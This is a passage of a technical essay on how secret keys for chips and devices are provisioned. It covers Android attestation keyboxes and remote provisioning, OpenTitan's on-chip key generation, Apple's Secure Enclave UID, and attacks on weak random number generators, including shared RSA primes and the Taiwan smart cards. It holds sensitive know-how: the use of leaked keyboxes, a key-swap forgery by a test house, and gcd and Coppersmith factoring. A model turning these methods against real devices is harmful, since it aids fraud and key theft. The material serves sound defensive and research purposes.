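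Only the customer's server checked the tokens' codes, so RSA could have deleted its copy of each seed after delivery and the tokens would still have worked. A customer that lost its seed file would then have needed new tokens.

### Android's shared factory keys

In Android's form of attestation, an app asks the phone's secure hardware to sign a certificate stating where the app's cryptographic key is stored and what software the phone booted. Google has required the feature since Android 8.0.

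The signature comes from an attestation key, which Google supplied for years. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install one of these keys on each phone. Google sent the secret keys to the phone makers, which injected them on the production line. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) now describes this practice as complex to operate and open to mismanagement of the keys. Google and the phone maker both saw every key, and so did any contractor whose equipment handled it unencrypted.

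Each was a batch key, which many phones shared so that apps could not tell the phones apart. The Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials* required this sharing for Android 9. A manufacturer could comply by using a new key for every 100,000 phones of a model, or a single key for a model that sold fewer.

Factories received and installed these batch keys in much the same way as device keys. Phone makers and their suppliers called a package of attestation keys and certificates a "keybox". *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from A-SIT Plus, an Austrian company that makes software for checking attestations, explains the leaks by how manufacturers stored these packages. Many put the keybox in the phone's ordinary file system, encrypted so that only that phone's secure hardware could read it.

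Android's reference code and suppliers' test tools often also accept an unencrypted keybox, which helps engineers get a new model working. Some manufacturers or suppliers used unencrypted keyboxes outside controlled testing, so anyone who could read the file could copy the private key. Google's certification rules forbid unencrypted keyboxes on phones for sale, but A-SIT Plus notes that fully automated checks for them are impractical. Google has to rely partly on manufacturers' assurances and on audits.

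#### Leaks and revocations

People who have modified their own phones can use a leaked key to make the phones pass an app's checks. A-SIT Plus considers leaked keys a poor tool for large-scale fraud, because criminals would need a steady supply of keys that Google hasn't revoked, and phishing is cheaper. An attacker with a specific target might use one as part of a larger operation.

Sellers offer working keyboxes online, and some advertise "VIP" versions that supposedly remain valid for months or years. A-SIT Plus warns that many of these offers are effectively scams. People who modify phones report that Google often revokes a traded key within days or a couple of weeks once many people use it. These reports are anecdotal and provide little evidence about how long a key lasts when its holder uses it sparingly.

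Google publishes a list of revoked and suspended keys, which servers that check attestations are supposed to consult. Each entry gives a certificate's serial number and can include a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw. Google's guide for app developers, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, states that leaked keys are always eligible for revocation. Google learns of leaks from its analysis of attestations in use, from social media and other public sites, and from security researchers.

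Revoking a leaked key also affects owners whose phones legitimately carry it. If each key is shared by a full batch of 100,000 phones, revoking ten keys would affect a million phones, and some apps might stop accepting them. Google normally revokes a leaked key within several days, but it considers the size of the impact and usually waits if it can securely give the affected phones new keys. A leaked key from a popular model may therefore stay valid longer than one from an obscure model, although both are equally useful to a thief.

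The public list can't be converted into a number of affected phones. Batch sizes vary, and each phone carries two factory keys, one for RSA and one for elliptic-curve signatures, so one leaked keybox can produce more than one entry.

#### Remote key provisioning

Google's replacement for factory keys separates a phone's permanent identity from the keys it uses for attestation. In *Upgrading Android Attestation*, Bires (2022) explains that each phone generates its own permanent key pair, and the private key never leaves the secure hardware. The factory reads the public key and uploads it to Google.

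When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the secure hardware generates a set of temporary attestation keys and sends their public halves to Google in a signed request. Google's server checks that the signature traces back to a public key from the factory, then issues certificates for the temporary keys. The phone keeps a supply of them and gives different apps different keys, so apps can't use the keys to link their data about the same phone. Previously, this privacy depended on sharing keys within a batch.

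Google itself could still have linked the temporary keys to the permanent one. Bires writes that, to prevent this, Google divided its servers so that the one that checks the phone's identity does not see the attestation keys. e Foundation's *Remote Provisioning HAL* preserves an early version of the design. In that version, the phone put a keyed checksum on its list of temporary keys and encrypted the checksum key for the server. One part of the server decrypted this key and checked that it came from a known phone. It then passed the key to another part, which verified the list and issued the certificates without learning which phone had sent the list.

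The certificates expire quickly. Bires said in 2022 that they lasted up to two months, and in August 2026 Google reported that phones were replacing their attestation keys every 14 days. A stolen temporary key therefore soon becomes useless, unlike a stolen factory key, which works until somebody notices and revokes it. If researchers find a flaw in a phone model's software, Google can stop issuing certificates to affected phones until they are repaired. It can also refuse certificates to a single phone.

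An attacker who extracted the permanent secret from one phone could still request certificates for other machines. Google's certificates therefore include the approximate number of certificates the phone has received in the past 30 days. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, a number many times the average can be a sign of abuse.

Under this system, the factory no longer has to keep attestation keys secret, but it must report public keys honestly. An employee who added their own public key to the upload could get Google to issue certificates to a phone that did not exist. The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, the current design document, describes a plan for the chip vendor to read out or certify the public key as well, so that the phone maker is not its only source. Phone makers may also sign their phones' public keys themselves instead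 of uploading each one immediately. Those that do have a signing key to protect and must first pass an audit of their factory's physical security, certification equipment and incident-handling procedures.

Google's documents also leave some doubt about who could see the permanent key. Bires writes that the phone generates it, and in the early design the phone creates it in the factory. In the current design, the phone derives it from a "unique device secret", and Google writes only that each device is "provisioned" with this secret. The chip vendor could see the permanent key if its equipment wrote the secret into the chip, but not if the chip made the secret itself. With remote provisioning, Google no longer needs to send private attestation keys to phone makers, but that doesn't show how every chip vendor creates the secret.

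#### The position in 2026

The change took longer than Google had planned. Remote provisioning became an option with Android 12, and Bires expected it to be mandatory in Android 13. Google's later documents conflict on whether Android 15 made support mandatory. The Android Open Source Project states that all devices must support it, while Google's developer guide says support was still optional. For phones that launch with Android 16, the developer guide says remote provisioning is the only method.

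Phones already sold with factory keys keep them. In February 2026 Google began issuing remotely provisioned certificates under a new root key, with a deadline of 10 April for all such certificates to use the new root. Bayton, a website about managing Android devices, confirms the switch. Factory keys still lead back to the old root, so servers have to accept both roots. The old root's current certificate runs until March 2042, and servers will need to check for leaked factory keys as long as they accept phones that depend on factory keys.

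Google states that leaks of attestation keys affect only the factory system. This is reasonable for leaks from factories, because they no longer receive the keys. An attacker could still, in principle, extract a key from a finished phone, but would gain that one phone's identity rather than a key shared by a whole batch.

### How far the cases count against injection

A SIM card and a SecurID token each share a symmetric secret with the computer that checks them, so a copy must exist outside the device. A device with a private key can avoid this, because the checking computer needs only the public key. On-chip generation would therefore have changed some of the four cases more than others.

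| Secret | Who needs it besides the device | Effect of generating it in the device |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper unit key | Nobody, except for government decryption | Would have prevented escrow unless the chip exported the key |
| SIM card secret | The phone network | The secret would still have had to travel to the network |
| SecurID seed | The customer's login server | The seed would still have had to reach the server, but RSA need not have kept a copy |
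| Android attestation key | Nobody | Would have kept the private key out of the factory |

The SIM and SecurID cases show that capable attackers look for files of secrets, and that the company holding such a file may not know, or may not say, how many secrets it has lost. A manufacturer that prepares private keys in advance creates the same kind of file. But the cases don't show that injected private keys are especially likely to leak, because these systems would have needed copies of their secrets even if the devices had generated them.

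The Android leaks are stronger evidence, since no server needed the private keys, but two features of the old system made the damage worse than injection alone would have. The first was that phones in a batch shared a key, so one leak could compromise the whole batch's attestations, and Google could not revoke the key without harming legitimate owners. Sharing also made misuse harder to spot, because a batch key normally appears on thousands of phones, while a unique key in use on two phones at once would be suspicious. The second was that some manufacturers handled keyboxes unencrypted in places where the rules did not allow it. A-SIT Plus rejects the conclusion that every phone without remote provisioning has a key that can leak, because many of these phones received keys that only their own hardware could decrypt.

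Google's replacement system changed several things at once. Each phone now has its own permanent key, short-lived certificates and no factory-installed private attestation keys, so any fall in abuse can't be credited to on-chip generation alone. Injecting a different permanent key into each phone would have solved part of the problem.

None of these cases gives a failure rate. Barnes and Willden point out that Google's public list contains only revoked or suspended keys, so it can't show what share of all factory keys leaked. Factories may have injected a very large number of keys without incident, and uneventful production runs are rarely reported. Thefts can also go unreported. The public learned of the SIM interceptions about five years later, and only because an insider released the documents. Android keys tend to attract attention when people sell them or use them widely, so the theft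 of an injected key might never be recorded if the thief rarely used it.

The Android case gives a reason to prefer on-chip generation when many companies make the devices. Google's rule against unencrypted keyboxes worked only if every manufacturer and supplier followed it, and some did not. With on-chip generation, a factory can't break such a rule because it never receives the private key.

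## Keys generated on the chip, with only the public key exported

A factory that never receives private keys still has to deliver each chip's public key to the issuer unaltered. OpenTitan calls on-chip generation the "self-generated" process and offers it as an alternative to injection. The project has published much of its factory software, so outsiders can compare the design with the code.

### OpenTitan's self-generated process

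OpenTitan numbers the steps PS0 to PS7. In PS0 and PS1, the tester unlocks the chip and loads the signed personalization program, as it does at the start of the injection process.

In PS2, the program draws all of the chip's secrets from the chip's own random number generator. It writes them into fuses and flash memory and locks the fuses.

In PS3, the chip derives its identity key pair from these secrets and sends out the public key Q. It also sends its identifier and an authentication tag,

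tag = MAC(K, label ‖ length ‖ identifier ‖ Q),

where ‖ joins values end to end, MAC is a keyed checksum function, and K is a secret that the chip shares with the appliance.

In PS4, the appliance recomputes the tag from the data it received. If the tags match, it signs a certificate for Q and returns it with a second tag, also computed with K. This message has a different label, so the tester can't pass off one kind of message as the other. In PS5, the chip checks the second tag and stores the certificate in flash memory.

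PS6 and PS7 match the end of the injection process. The tester loads the factory image, and the restarted chip reports whether its key matches the certificate.

The private key never leaves the chip. The tester relays no secrets except the unlock tokens, so the appliance doesn't need to encrypt what it sends back.

### The published factory program

OpenTitan's *ft_personalize.c*, the program that generates the secrets and collects the certificates, follows the same order but differs in some details. The chip writes the whole certificate except for the signature, whereas in the specification it exports only a public key and the appliance writes the certificate. The certificate includes hashes of four areas of fuses that hold the chip's settings and the public keys it accepts for checking software, so the issuer's signature covers the configuration as well as the key. Before it finishes, the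 program checks that the settings finally written to the fuses match those in the certificate.

The chip also derives two key pairs tied to its firmware and signs their certificates itself. It signs the first certificate with the device key before the issuer has certified the device key.

One value, the hash of the chip's failure-analysis token, still comes from outside. The chip stores this hash beside its root secret but does not use the hash to derive its identity key.

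The program file has no code for the authentication tag, but it calls extension functions, which a manufacturer can supply, just before the chip exports its certificates. OpenTitan's *flash_info_fields.c* reserves a page of flash memory for the wafer authentication secret, which protects the certificate data, according to *Provisioning System*. If a manufacturer used the published program and nothing else added the tag, the private key would stay inside the chip but the public key would have no protection on its way to the issuer.

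### When the private key stays inside

A chip that generates its own key can still leak it during manufacture. A debug port lets the tester stop the processor and read its memory. Scan testing links the chip's storage cells into long chains, so the tester can shift their contents out and look for defects. If either is available while the chip holds its key, the key is exposed.

In OpenTitan, these functions depend on the chip's manufacturing state. The following table combines information from OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, its *Programmer's Guide* for the fuse controller, and the checks in the factory program.

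| State | Debug port | Scan testing | Hardware accepts a root secret | Program generates secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked for testing | Open | Open | No | No |
| Development | Open | Closed | Yes | Yes |
| Production | Closed | Closed | Yes | Yes |
| Returned for failure analysis | Open | Open | Yes | No |

A chip in the development state can generate its secrets while a debugger is attached, so the factory might be able to read them. OpenTitan intends this state for engineers developing software, and a chip in it can never move to production. The chip's certificate should also reveal its state. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* includes an operating mode field, with one value for production chips whose debug functions are off and another for chips that don't fully meet that standard. A verifier that ignored this field could accept a key that the factory had read.

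The vendor can reopen the debug functions of a production chip by supplying its failure-analysis token. To protect the keys, the hardware derives them partly from the manufacturing state, so a reopened chip derives different keys from the ones it had in production. A manufacturer can also choose a production state that never allows reopening.

#### Trustworthy software

In OpenTitan's *personalize.c*, the personalization program gets two 256-bit values, called shares, from the random number generator and writes both to fuses. Combining the shares bit by bit gives the root secret. Splitting the secret this way makes it harder to recover by measuring the chip's power use, but the program briefly holds both shares in ordinary memory. A malicious version of the program could send the shares out through the serial port, or use numbers its author had chosen in advance.

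The buyer therefore has to trust whoever controls the program's signing key and reviews its code. The published program begins by printing its own hash, so the factory can record which version handled each chip. This helps with honest mistakes, but a malicious program could print the hash of the approved version.

The chip still needs trustworthy software after it leaves the factory. In OpenTitan's design, the chip's first updatable firmware, which the vendor signs, derives the device key again when it needs to issue a new certificate. It must erase the key before starting any other software. According to the specification, the key depends on a hash of this firmware, so a version rewritten to export the key would derive a different key.

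#### Locked fuses and a single generation

If a tester could write to the fuses after the chip stored its secret but before it computed Q, the tester could turn every remaining 0 into a 1, replacing the random secret with a predictable one. The chip would then export the matching public key with a valid tag.

OpenTitan's fuse controller returns an error if software tries to write to a location that already has data, and locking the fuses blocks all further writes. A lock takes effect only after the next reset, so the program restarts the chip after writing the secrets and before computing the key pair. The lock also stops software from reading the root secret, so only the hardware that derives keys can use it.

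The chip must also not generate a second root secret. If it did, its certificate might no longer match its key. A dishonest tester could also repeat the process at abnormal voltages or temperatures until the generator gave a poor result. OpenTitan's program skips the generation step if the fuses are already locked. *personalize.h* gives a practical reason for this check, which is to let the factory rerun the program after an interruption.

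Even when all these conditions hold, the key is only as unpredictable as the random number generator. OpenTitan's program rejects a share if it finds obvious faults, such as a block of all ones. This can catch a failed generator, but a weak or sabotaged one could pass the check and produce a key that outsiders can guess.

### Apple's Secure Enclave identifiers

Apple has generated one of its phones' secret keys on the chip since the A9 of 2015. This key, called the unique ID (UID), is the root key of each chip's Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor. The iPhone Wiki's *UID key*, a community reference page, describes it as a 256-bit encryption key that factories previously wrote into the chip from outside.

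According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the Secure Enclave in an A9 or later chip generates the UID with its own TRNG during manufacture, and software running entirely inside the Secure Enclave writes it to the fuses. Apple says the UID is therefore not available to Apple or its suppliers. The debug port can't access it either. Even the Secure Enclave's operating system can't read keys derived from the UID and can only instruct the hardware to use them.

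The iPhone Wiki also quotes an assurance from Apple that the UID is "not recorded". For a chip whose UID came from outside, this assurance depended on the conduct of Apple and its suppliers, whose equipment had handled the key. With on-chip generation, the factory has no UID to record if the process works as Apple describes, but outsiders still have to trust that description.

Unlike a device key, the UID is mainly used to protect the owner's data. If someone moves the storage chip from one phone to another, for instance, the second phone can't read the files. No other computer needs to recognize the UID, so the factory doesn't have to export or certify anything for this purpose. The Secure Enclave can also derive signing keys from the UID. If Apple wanted to recognize a phone by such a key, it would need a trustworthy way to get the public key from the phone.

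### EPIC, an early proposal against chip piracy

Chip designers proposed on-chip key generation partly as a defense against their own foundries. A foundry that has a chip's layout can make more chips than the designer ordered and sell the surplus. Roy, Koushanfar and Markov proposed EPIC ("Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits") in 2008 to prevent this.

*Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (El Massad, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) explains the basic method, in which the designer adds logic gates to the circuit, each controlled by one bit of a secret unlocking key. A wrong bit makes a wire behave like an inverter, or an inverter like a wire, so the chip generally gives wrong results until it has the right key. The foundry never learns this key, which is the same for every copy of the design.

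The full EPIC protocol adds a key pair for each chip. The chip generates the pair when it first powers up, stores the private key and exports the public key. The foundry sends the public key to the designer, who encrypts the common unlocking key so that only that chip can decrypt it. The foundry can't use the encrypted key on another chip, so it has to request one for each chip it wants to sell, and the designer can count the requests.

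But the designer has to know that the public key came from a chip. A foundry could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and submit the public key as if a new chip had produced it. If the designer accepted it, the foundry could decrypt the reply, learn the common unlocking key, and then make a version of the circuit without the lock.

El Massad and colleagues attacked the lock itself and, in tests on eight benchmark circuits, recovered a significant fraction of the key bits from the locked design alone. Earlier attacks had used a working chip's inputs and outputs to recover keys of up to 128 bits. These attacks are a serious problem for EPIC as a defense against piracy, but they don't reveal the private keys that the chips generate.

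### Swapping the public key

A factory can email, log and back up a chip's public key without harm because the key isn't secret, but it must not be altered before the issuer signs the certificate. This is easier to ensure than the secrecy of a private key, because swapping the public key is useful only until the issuer signs. A thief can use a copied private key for as long as verifiers accept the chip. Signing can happen within seconds if an appliance on the same premises as the tester does it. If the customer issues the certificates after delivery, it may take weeks, and the list of public keys needs protection throughout.

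Suppose chip 5001 generates a private key d and exports Q = dG through the tester. A dishonest test house programs the tester to discard Q. The test house then picks its own private key d′ on an ordinary computer, calculates Q′ = d′G, and sends the issuer Q′ with the identifier 5001. If the issuer cannot detect the swap, it signs a certificate stating that Q′ belongs to chip 5001.

The test house can now write an attestation report that describes chip 5001 as running approved software, and sign it with d′, without using any chip or learning d. The verifier checks the signature with Q′, the key in the certificate, and accepts the report because Q′ = d′G.

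The real chip 5001 now has a certificate that doesn't match its key. In OpenTitan's PS7, the chip would detect the mismatch but report it to the tester, which the test house controls. If the test house shipped the chip anyway, the customer would notice as soon as the chip failed an attestation.

A careful thief would therefore use the identifiers of chips that nobody will receive. If 1% of a million chips fail after being assigned identifiers, the test house has up to 10,000 identifiers to choose from. It could also request a second certificate for a working chip, if the issuer allowed that. An issuer can make both methods riskier by refusing to certify the same identifier twice and by comparing its certificates with the chips that customers receive. OpenTitan's appliance sends each certificate to a device registry, which would provide the certificate records for this comparison.

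#### Why proof of possession doesn't help

Issuers commonly require proof of possession, which is a signature on the certificate request made with the private key matching the public key in the request. The test house can produce this signature because it has the private key d′. The issuer verifies the signature with the public key Q′, the only key it has received, and the calculation works just as it did for the false report.

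Proof of possession prevents someone from obtaining a certificate for a public key without having the matching private key. It doesn't show whether the private key is in a chip or on a laptop. The data that OpenTitan's program exports already includes such a proof, because the chip signs its first firmware certificate with the device key. A test house could produce an equally valid set of certificates with d′.

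To tell the chip from the laptop, the issuer needs something it already associates with the chip. Once a chip has a genuine certificate, its device key can serve this purpose. For example, when an owner wants to send secrets to an OpenTitan chip in the field, the chip generates a temporary public key and signs it with a key the owner can trace to the chip's certificate. In the factory, the chip has no certificate yet, so OpenTitan relies on the shared secret K.

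OpenTitan also lets a vendor omit the issuer's signature. The chip signs its own certificate, and verifiers look up its public key in a registry of genuine chips. Like an issuer, the registry has to authenticate public keys, because a tester that could add Q′ to the registry would gain as much as one that could get a certificate for it.

### How the authentication tag works, and when it fails

The tester sees the label, the length, the identifier, Q and the tag. To replace Q with Q′, it would need the value

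MAC(K, label ‖ length ‖ identifier ‖ Q′).

If the MAC function is secure, someone without K can't use the tags of other messages to compute this one. A random guess at a 256-bit tag has a 1 in 2^256 chance of being right. The tester also can't attach chip 5001's public key to another identifier, because the tag covers both the key and the identifier.

The tag shows only that the sender had K, so on-chip generation, like injection, depends on the foundry and the test house not colluding. A foundry that runs the wafer test can copy K as its tester passes it to the die, but the certificate request is handled by the test house, a separate company that doesn't have K. Together, the two firms could get a certificate for Q′. This wouldn't reveal d, but they could sign false reports without it.

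The assumption is enough only if two further conditions hold. First, the test house must not be able to read K from the chip. K is already in flash memory when the test house reopens the chip's debug functions at the start of final test, so the hardware must block access to the page that holds K while the chip is in its test states.

Second, the foundry must not be able to request certificates on its own. Its tester also connects to a provisioning appliance to get K and the unlock tokens. OpenTitan authenticates these connections with per-product tokens and, optionally, per-machine certificates. If the appliance accepted certificate requests from the foundry's account, the foundry could submit Q′ with a valid tag without the test house.

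OpenTitan says it has considered some mitigations for collusion but does not describe them. A vendor could run the wafer test itself, so that no outside company handled K. This would mean buying test equipment and shipping wafers to another site, which a small vendor may not be able to afford.

### The objection that the vendor can forge identities anyway

On-chip generation also hides the device key from the chip vendor. A skeptic can argue that this is pointless if the vendor is also the issuer:

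1. A verifier accepts any key that has a valid certificate from the vendor.
2. The vendor can generate a key itself and sign a certificate for it.
3. The vendor can therefore sign false reports in the name of any chip.
4. A copy of the chip's own private key would let the vendor do the same thing and nothing more.

If all this is true, hiding the device key gives a buyer no protection from the vendor. A buyer who trusts the vendor not to issue false certificates might as well trust it to inject keys and delete its copies.

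The argument is sound if the verifier checks only the vendor's signature, the device key only signs reports, and the vendor is the only threat. Many real systems may fit this description. The argument doesn't apply if the customer issues the certificates, because the vendor can't certify a key of its own. Even if the vendor issues them, a copy of the device key can be more useful than a false certificate.

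#### Impersonating an existing chip

Suppose a company installs chip 5001 in a server and records its public key Q. The vendor later issues a false certificate that assigns chip 5001 a different key, Q′. A verifier that compares Q′ with the recorded key will reject it. If the vendor had a copy of the private key d, it could sign false reports that verify under Q. Hiding d from the vendor therefore protects buyers who keep a record of their chips' public keys.

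When an OpenTitan chip gets a new owner, its firmware randomly generates a new owner secret, from which the chip derives a separate identity key. The owner can certify this key under its own authority, and its servers can then ignore the vendor's certificates. The vendor can still reopen a chip for failure analysis, but the hardware first erases the owner's data from flash memory. The change of state also alters the derived keys, so the vendor can't pass the reopened chip off as the owner's.

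The first contact remains a weak point because the owner has to decide whether the chip is genuine before recording its public key, and may have only the vendor's certificate to go by. A dishonest vendor could supply a doctored device with a certified public key whose private key the vendor knows.

False certificates can also leave evidence. If someone finds two vendor-signed certificates that give different keys for chip 5001, the vendor has to explain them. A report signed with a copy of d, however, looks exactly like one from the chip, so the chip's owner may be blamed for it.

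#### Decrypting data meant for the chip

A false certificate cannot be used to read data already encrypted for the real chip. A vendor that has the decryption key, or the seed from which the chip derives it, can decrypt previously recorded messages as well as new ones, without interfering with anything.

Apple's Secure Enclave combines the UID with the owner's passcode to protect the data on the phone. On an older phone, someone with the UID and a copy of the encrypted storage could try all million six-digit passcodes on other computers, where the phone's limit on wrong attempts would not apply. Newer phones also require a secret from a separate storage chip. A false certificate for the phone would not help anyone decrypt the data on either an older or a newer phone.

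This reply is weaker for a key that only signs attestation reports. In a well-designed protocol, the chip generates a temporary encryption key for each session and includes it in the signed report. A vendor with a copy of d could intercept a new session and substitute its own temporary key, but could not decrypt earlier sessions. It could do much the same with a false certificate, unless the other party had recorded Q.

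In OpenTitan's injection process, however, the vendor's appliance generates the chip's root secrets, which feed into other keys besides the identity key. The vendor could recompute any key that depends only on values it has, including keys that encrypt stored data. The owner secret limits this, because the chip generates it after leaving the vendor.

#### Theft and compelled disclosure

On-chip key generation is useful even when the vendor is honest, because an honest vendor can still lose its data to an intruder or be ordered by a government to hand it over. If the vendor has stored the device keys, anyone who obtains a copy of the database could compromise every chip it has sold. If the chips generated their own keys, the vendor has to protect only the issuer's signing key, which it can keep in a hardware security module that never releases it.

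A government could instead order the vendor to sign a false certificate. That requires the vendor's active help, possibly for each chip separately, and it works only from then on. Handing over stored keys takes less effort and can also expose old data. In some countries it may be legally easier to demand existing records than to make a company create something new, but vendors can't rely on this everywhere.

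Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016 shows how such a demand can arise. The FBI had an iPhone 5c used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. A US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. If Apple had kept a copy of the phone's UID, the government could have asked for that instead. A vendor that keeps no copies of device keys has less to hand over, but a government can still ask it to sign software.

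#### Detecting a second certificate

A public log could make false certificates easier to detect. Web browsers already use such logs for website certificates, in a system called Certificate Transparency. The log's operator can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. A short hash summarizes the whole log, and anyone can check that a certificate is included by combining the certificate's hash with a few others and comparing the result with the summary. For a log of a billion certificates, the proof needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

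If verifiers rejected any chip certificate that wasn't in the log, the vendor would have to publish a false certificate before using it. The owner of chip 5001 could then watch for a second entry with that identifier. The log would be much less useful with injected keys, because someone with a copy of d can use the chip's existing certificate without adding an entry. If the key was generated on the chip, the vendor can't sign for the chip unless it certifies another key or extracts the original from the hardware.

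OpenTitan's device registry, which is not a log of this kind, contains certificates and lists of revoked certificates. Only authorized parties can add entries. OpenTitan likens trusting the registry to trusting the vendor's own certification system, so the registry doesn't give buyers an independent check on a vendor that runs it.

Even with a public log, the vendor could certify a key for a chip it never made, and no owner would be watching for that identifier. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the number of certificates with the number of chips produced, using production figures from someone other than the vendor. Vendors may object to publishing every certificate, because competitors could count their output. The log could store hashes instead of readable identifiers, but the number of entries would still show roughly how many chips the vendor had certified.

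## Weak random number generators and keys that outsiders can compute

If a chip picks its device key from too few possibilities, an outsider can try them all against the chip's public key. Researchers have broken keys from certified smart cards in a similar way, without touching the cards.

### Min-entropy and repeated keys

The length of a key doesn't show how hard it is to guess. NIST measures the unpredictability of a noise source by its min-entropy. If p is the probability of the most likely output, the min-entropy in bits is

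H = −log₂ p.

A perfect 256-bit generator produces each output with probability 1/2^256, so its min-entropy is 256 bits. If the generator sticks in one chip out of 1,000 and produces only zeros, but works perfectly in the rest, the min-entropy falls to about 10 bits, because 2^10 is about 1,000. Shannon entropy, a more familiar measure based on averages, would still be almost 256 bits, even though a single guess of all zeros breaks one chip in 1,000.

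A generator with 2^32 equally likely outputs has 32 bits of min-entropy, even if software stretches each output into a 256-bit key. If a processor core computes 50,000 public keys per second, it can compute the public keys for all 2^32 outputs in about a day. An attacker can compare each result with the public keys of every chip sold, so attacking a whole product line takes hardly more work than attacking one chip.

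Weak generators sometimes reveal themselves by giving two chips the same key. Among N chips there are about N²/2 pairs. With k bits of real randomness, meaning 2^k equally likely keys, each pair matches with probability 1/2^k, so the expected number of matching pairs is about

N²/2^(k+1).

For 100,000 chips and 32 bits, this is 10^10/2^33, or roughly one pair.

A lack of duplicates proves much less. If the generator supplies 48 bits of randomness for each key, the expected number of matching pairs among a million chips is about 0.002, so the manufacturer would almost certainly find none. But an attacker with 1,000 of the same processor cores could try all 2^48 possibilities in about two months and recover every key. In a run this size, duplicates are likely only if the generator supplies fewer than about 39 bits.

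### RSA keys that share a prime

RSA keys can be insecure even when no two are identical. Each public key contains a modulus, which is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. If two chips happen to share one prime, anyone with both public keys can break them by calculating the greatest common divisor of the two moduli, the same calculation used to simplify fractions.

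Take the moduli 143 and 187. Euclid's algorithm finds their greatest common divisor by repeatedly taking remainders:

- 187 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 143.
- 143 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 44.
- 44 leaves no remainder when divided by 11.

The greatest common divisor is therefore 11. The attacker divides 143 and 187 by 11 to get the other two primes, 13 and 17. If the first key's public exponent is 7, its private exponent is 103, because 7 × 103 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (11 − 1)(13 − 1) = 120.

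The calculation is just as easy with real keys. When *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues, 2012) examined such failures, nobody had publicly factored a properly generated 1024-bit modulus, but a computer could find the greatest common divisor of two moduli of that size in about 15 microseconds.

### Network devices that generated keys too early

Heninger and colleagues scanned the public internet for servers using TLS, which secures web connections, and SSH, which secures remote logins. They collected 5.8 million different TLS certificates and 6.2 million SSH keys. With an older public collection added, they had about 11 million RSA moduli to compare.

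Comparing the moduli pair by pair would have taken 30 years. The researchers instead multiplied them all into one number, P. For each modulus N, they calculated the remainder of P divided by N², divided that remainder by N, and took the greatest common divisor of the result and N. A divisor other than 1 meant that N shared a prime with another modulus. The calculation took 1.3 hours on rented computers and cost about $5.

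Researchers obtained the private keys of 64,081 TLS servers, or 0.50% of those scanned. Nearly all the weak keys they could trace came from routers, firewalls, server management cards and similar devices. Some IBM management cards used only nine primes, which can form just 36 different pairs, so the min-entropy of such a key is about five bits. The researchers found 576 of these cards online.

To find the cause, the researchers examined Linux, which many of these devices ran. Linux collected randomness from events such as keystrokes and disk activity, but a router starting for the first time may have neither a keyboard nor a disk. The researchers disabled the sources that a simple device would lack and started a test computer 1,000 times. Linux's output was entirely predictable at the point when the SSH server would normally request random numbers.

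Shared primes arose when two devices started in the same state and generated the same first prime. The OpenSSL software library mixed in the time, in whole seconds, whenever it drew random numbers. If the clock ticked at slightly different points in the two devices' searches for a second prime, their second primes differed. The researchers reproduced this effect by generating 14 million keys under controlled conditions.

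Finished products had generated most of these keys themselves, without a certified noise source, so the failure rate can't be applied to device keys made with a TRNG. However, a chip on a tester is in a similar position because it is starting for the first time, has no saved randomness and runs the same program as every other chip. If the program doesn't wait for the TRNG to deliver enough random bits, the chip could generate a weak key even though its noise source works.

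Heninger and colleagues notified the manufacturers they could identify. *Weak keys remain widespread in network devices*, a follow-up by Hastings, Fried and Heninger, examined whether the manufacturers had fixed their products and found that weak keys were still widespread.

### Taiwan's citizen cards

Taiwan issues its citizens smart cards for filing taxes and using other services online. The card generates an RSA key pair on-chip when an official puts it into a reader at a government office, instead of at a factory. The private key stays in the card, and a government authority certifies the public key.

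Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, downloaded the public certificates, which contained about 2.1 million different 1024-bit moduli. Searching for shared primes took 45 minutes and broke 103 keys.

One prime appeared in 46 of the keys. It was the first prime above 2^511 + 2^510. A card produces this prime if its generator returns only zeros and the software sets the two highest bits to 1, then searches upward for a prime. Other primes came from short repeating bit patterns, such as 001.

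The researchers worked out how the cards turned these patterns into primes. They listed the 164 primes that patterns of 1, 3, 5 or 7 bits would produce and tried dividing every modulus by each of them. These tests, along with tests of some longer patterns, raised the total to 125 broken keys.

In other cards, a few bits differed from the pattern. For these, the researchers used Coppersmith's method, which can calculate the rest of a prime from the modulus if the attacker knows at least half of the prime's bits. In total, they factored 184 keys. Of these, 81 shared no prime with any other key, so a search for shared primes could not have found them.

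#### Certified, with the tests switched off

The cards used a Renesas chip whose hardware generator sometimes got stuck in a short cycle. The chip came with tests for such failures, but some cards didn't run them. The certification authority estimated that it had issued about 10,000 such cards and blamed human error. If all 184 keys came from those cards, and each card had the usual two keys, the researchers broke just under 1% of the cards' keys.

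Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified the chip at level EAL4+ under Common Criteria, an international security evaluation scheme. The US and Canadian governments had certified the card under FIPS 140-2, their standard for cryptographic equipment.

The researchers' website, also called *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, explains how the cards were certified despite the fault. The FIPS certificate covered only the card's "FIPS mode", which included the tests, but the card also had a mode without them. The Common Criteria report left further processing of the random numbers to the card's software developer, with no means of enforcing this. In the mode without tests, the software used the generator's raw output. Hashing the output would have hidden the patterns and made Coppersmith's method useless, but cards with completely stuck generators would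 still have produced the same primes.

The authority at first revoked only the 103 certificates with shared primes. Bernstein and colleagues objected that a repeated prime is evidence that the generator itself is faulty, and that every card using it should be replaced. After they reported the further keys, the authority began tracing the rest of the batch through 408 registration offices.

### ROCA, a flaw in the method of making primes

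A chip with a sound noise source can still generate weak keys if its software uses the random numbers badly. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, October 2017) described such a flaw in a software library for Infineon's security chips. The flaw is known as ROCA, after the paper's title.

The library built each prime in the form

p = kM + (65537^a mod M),

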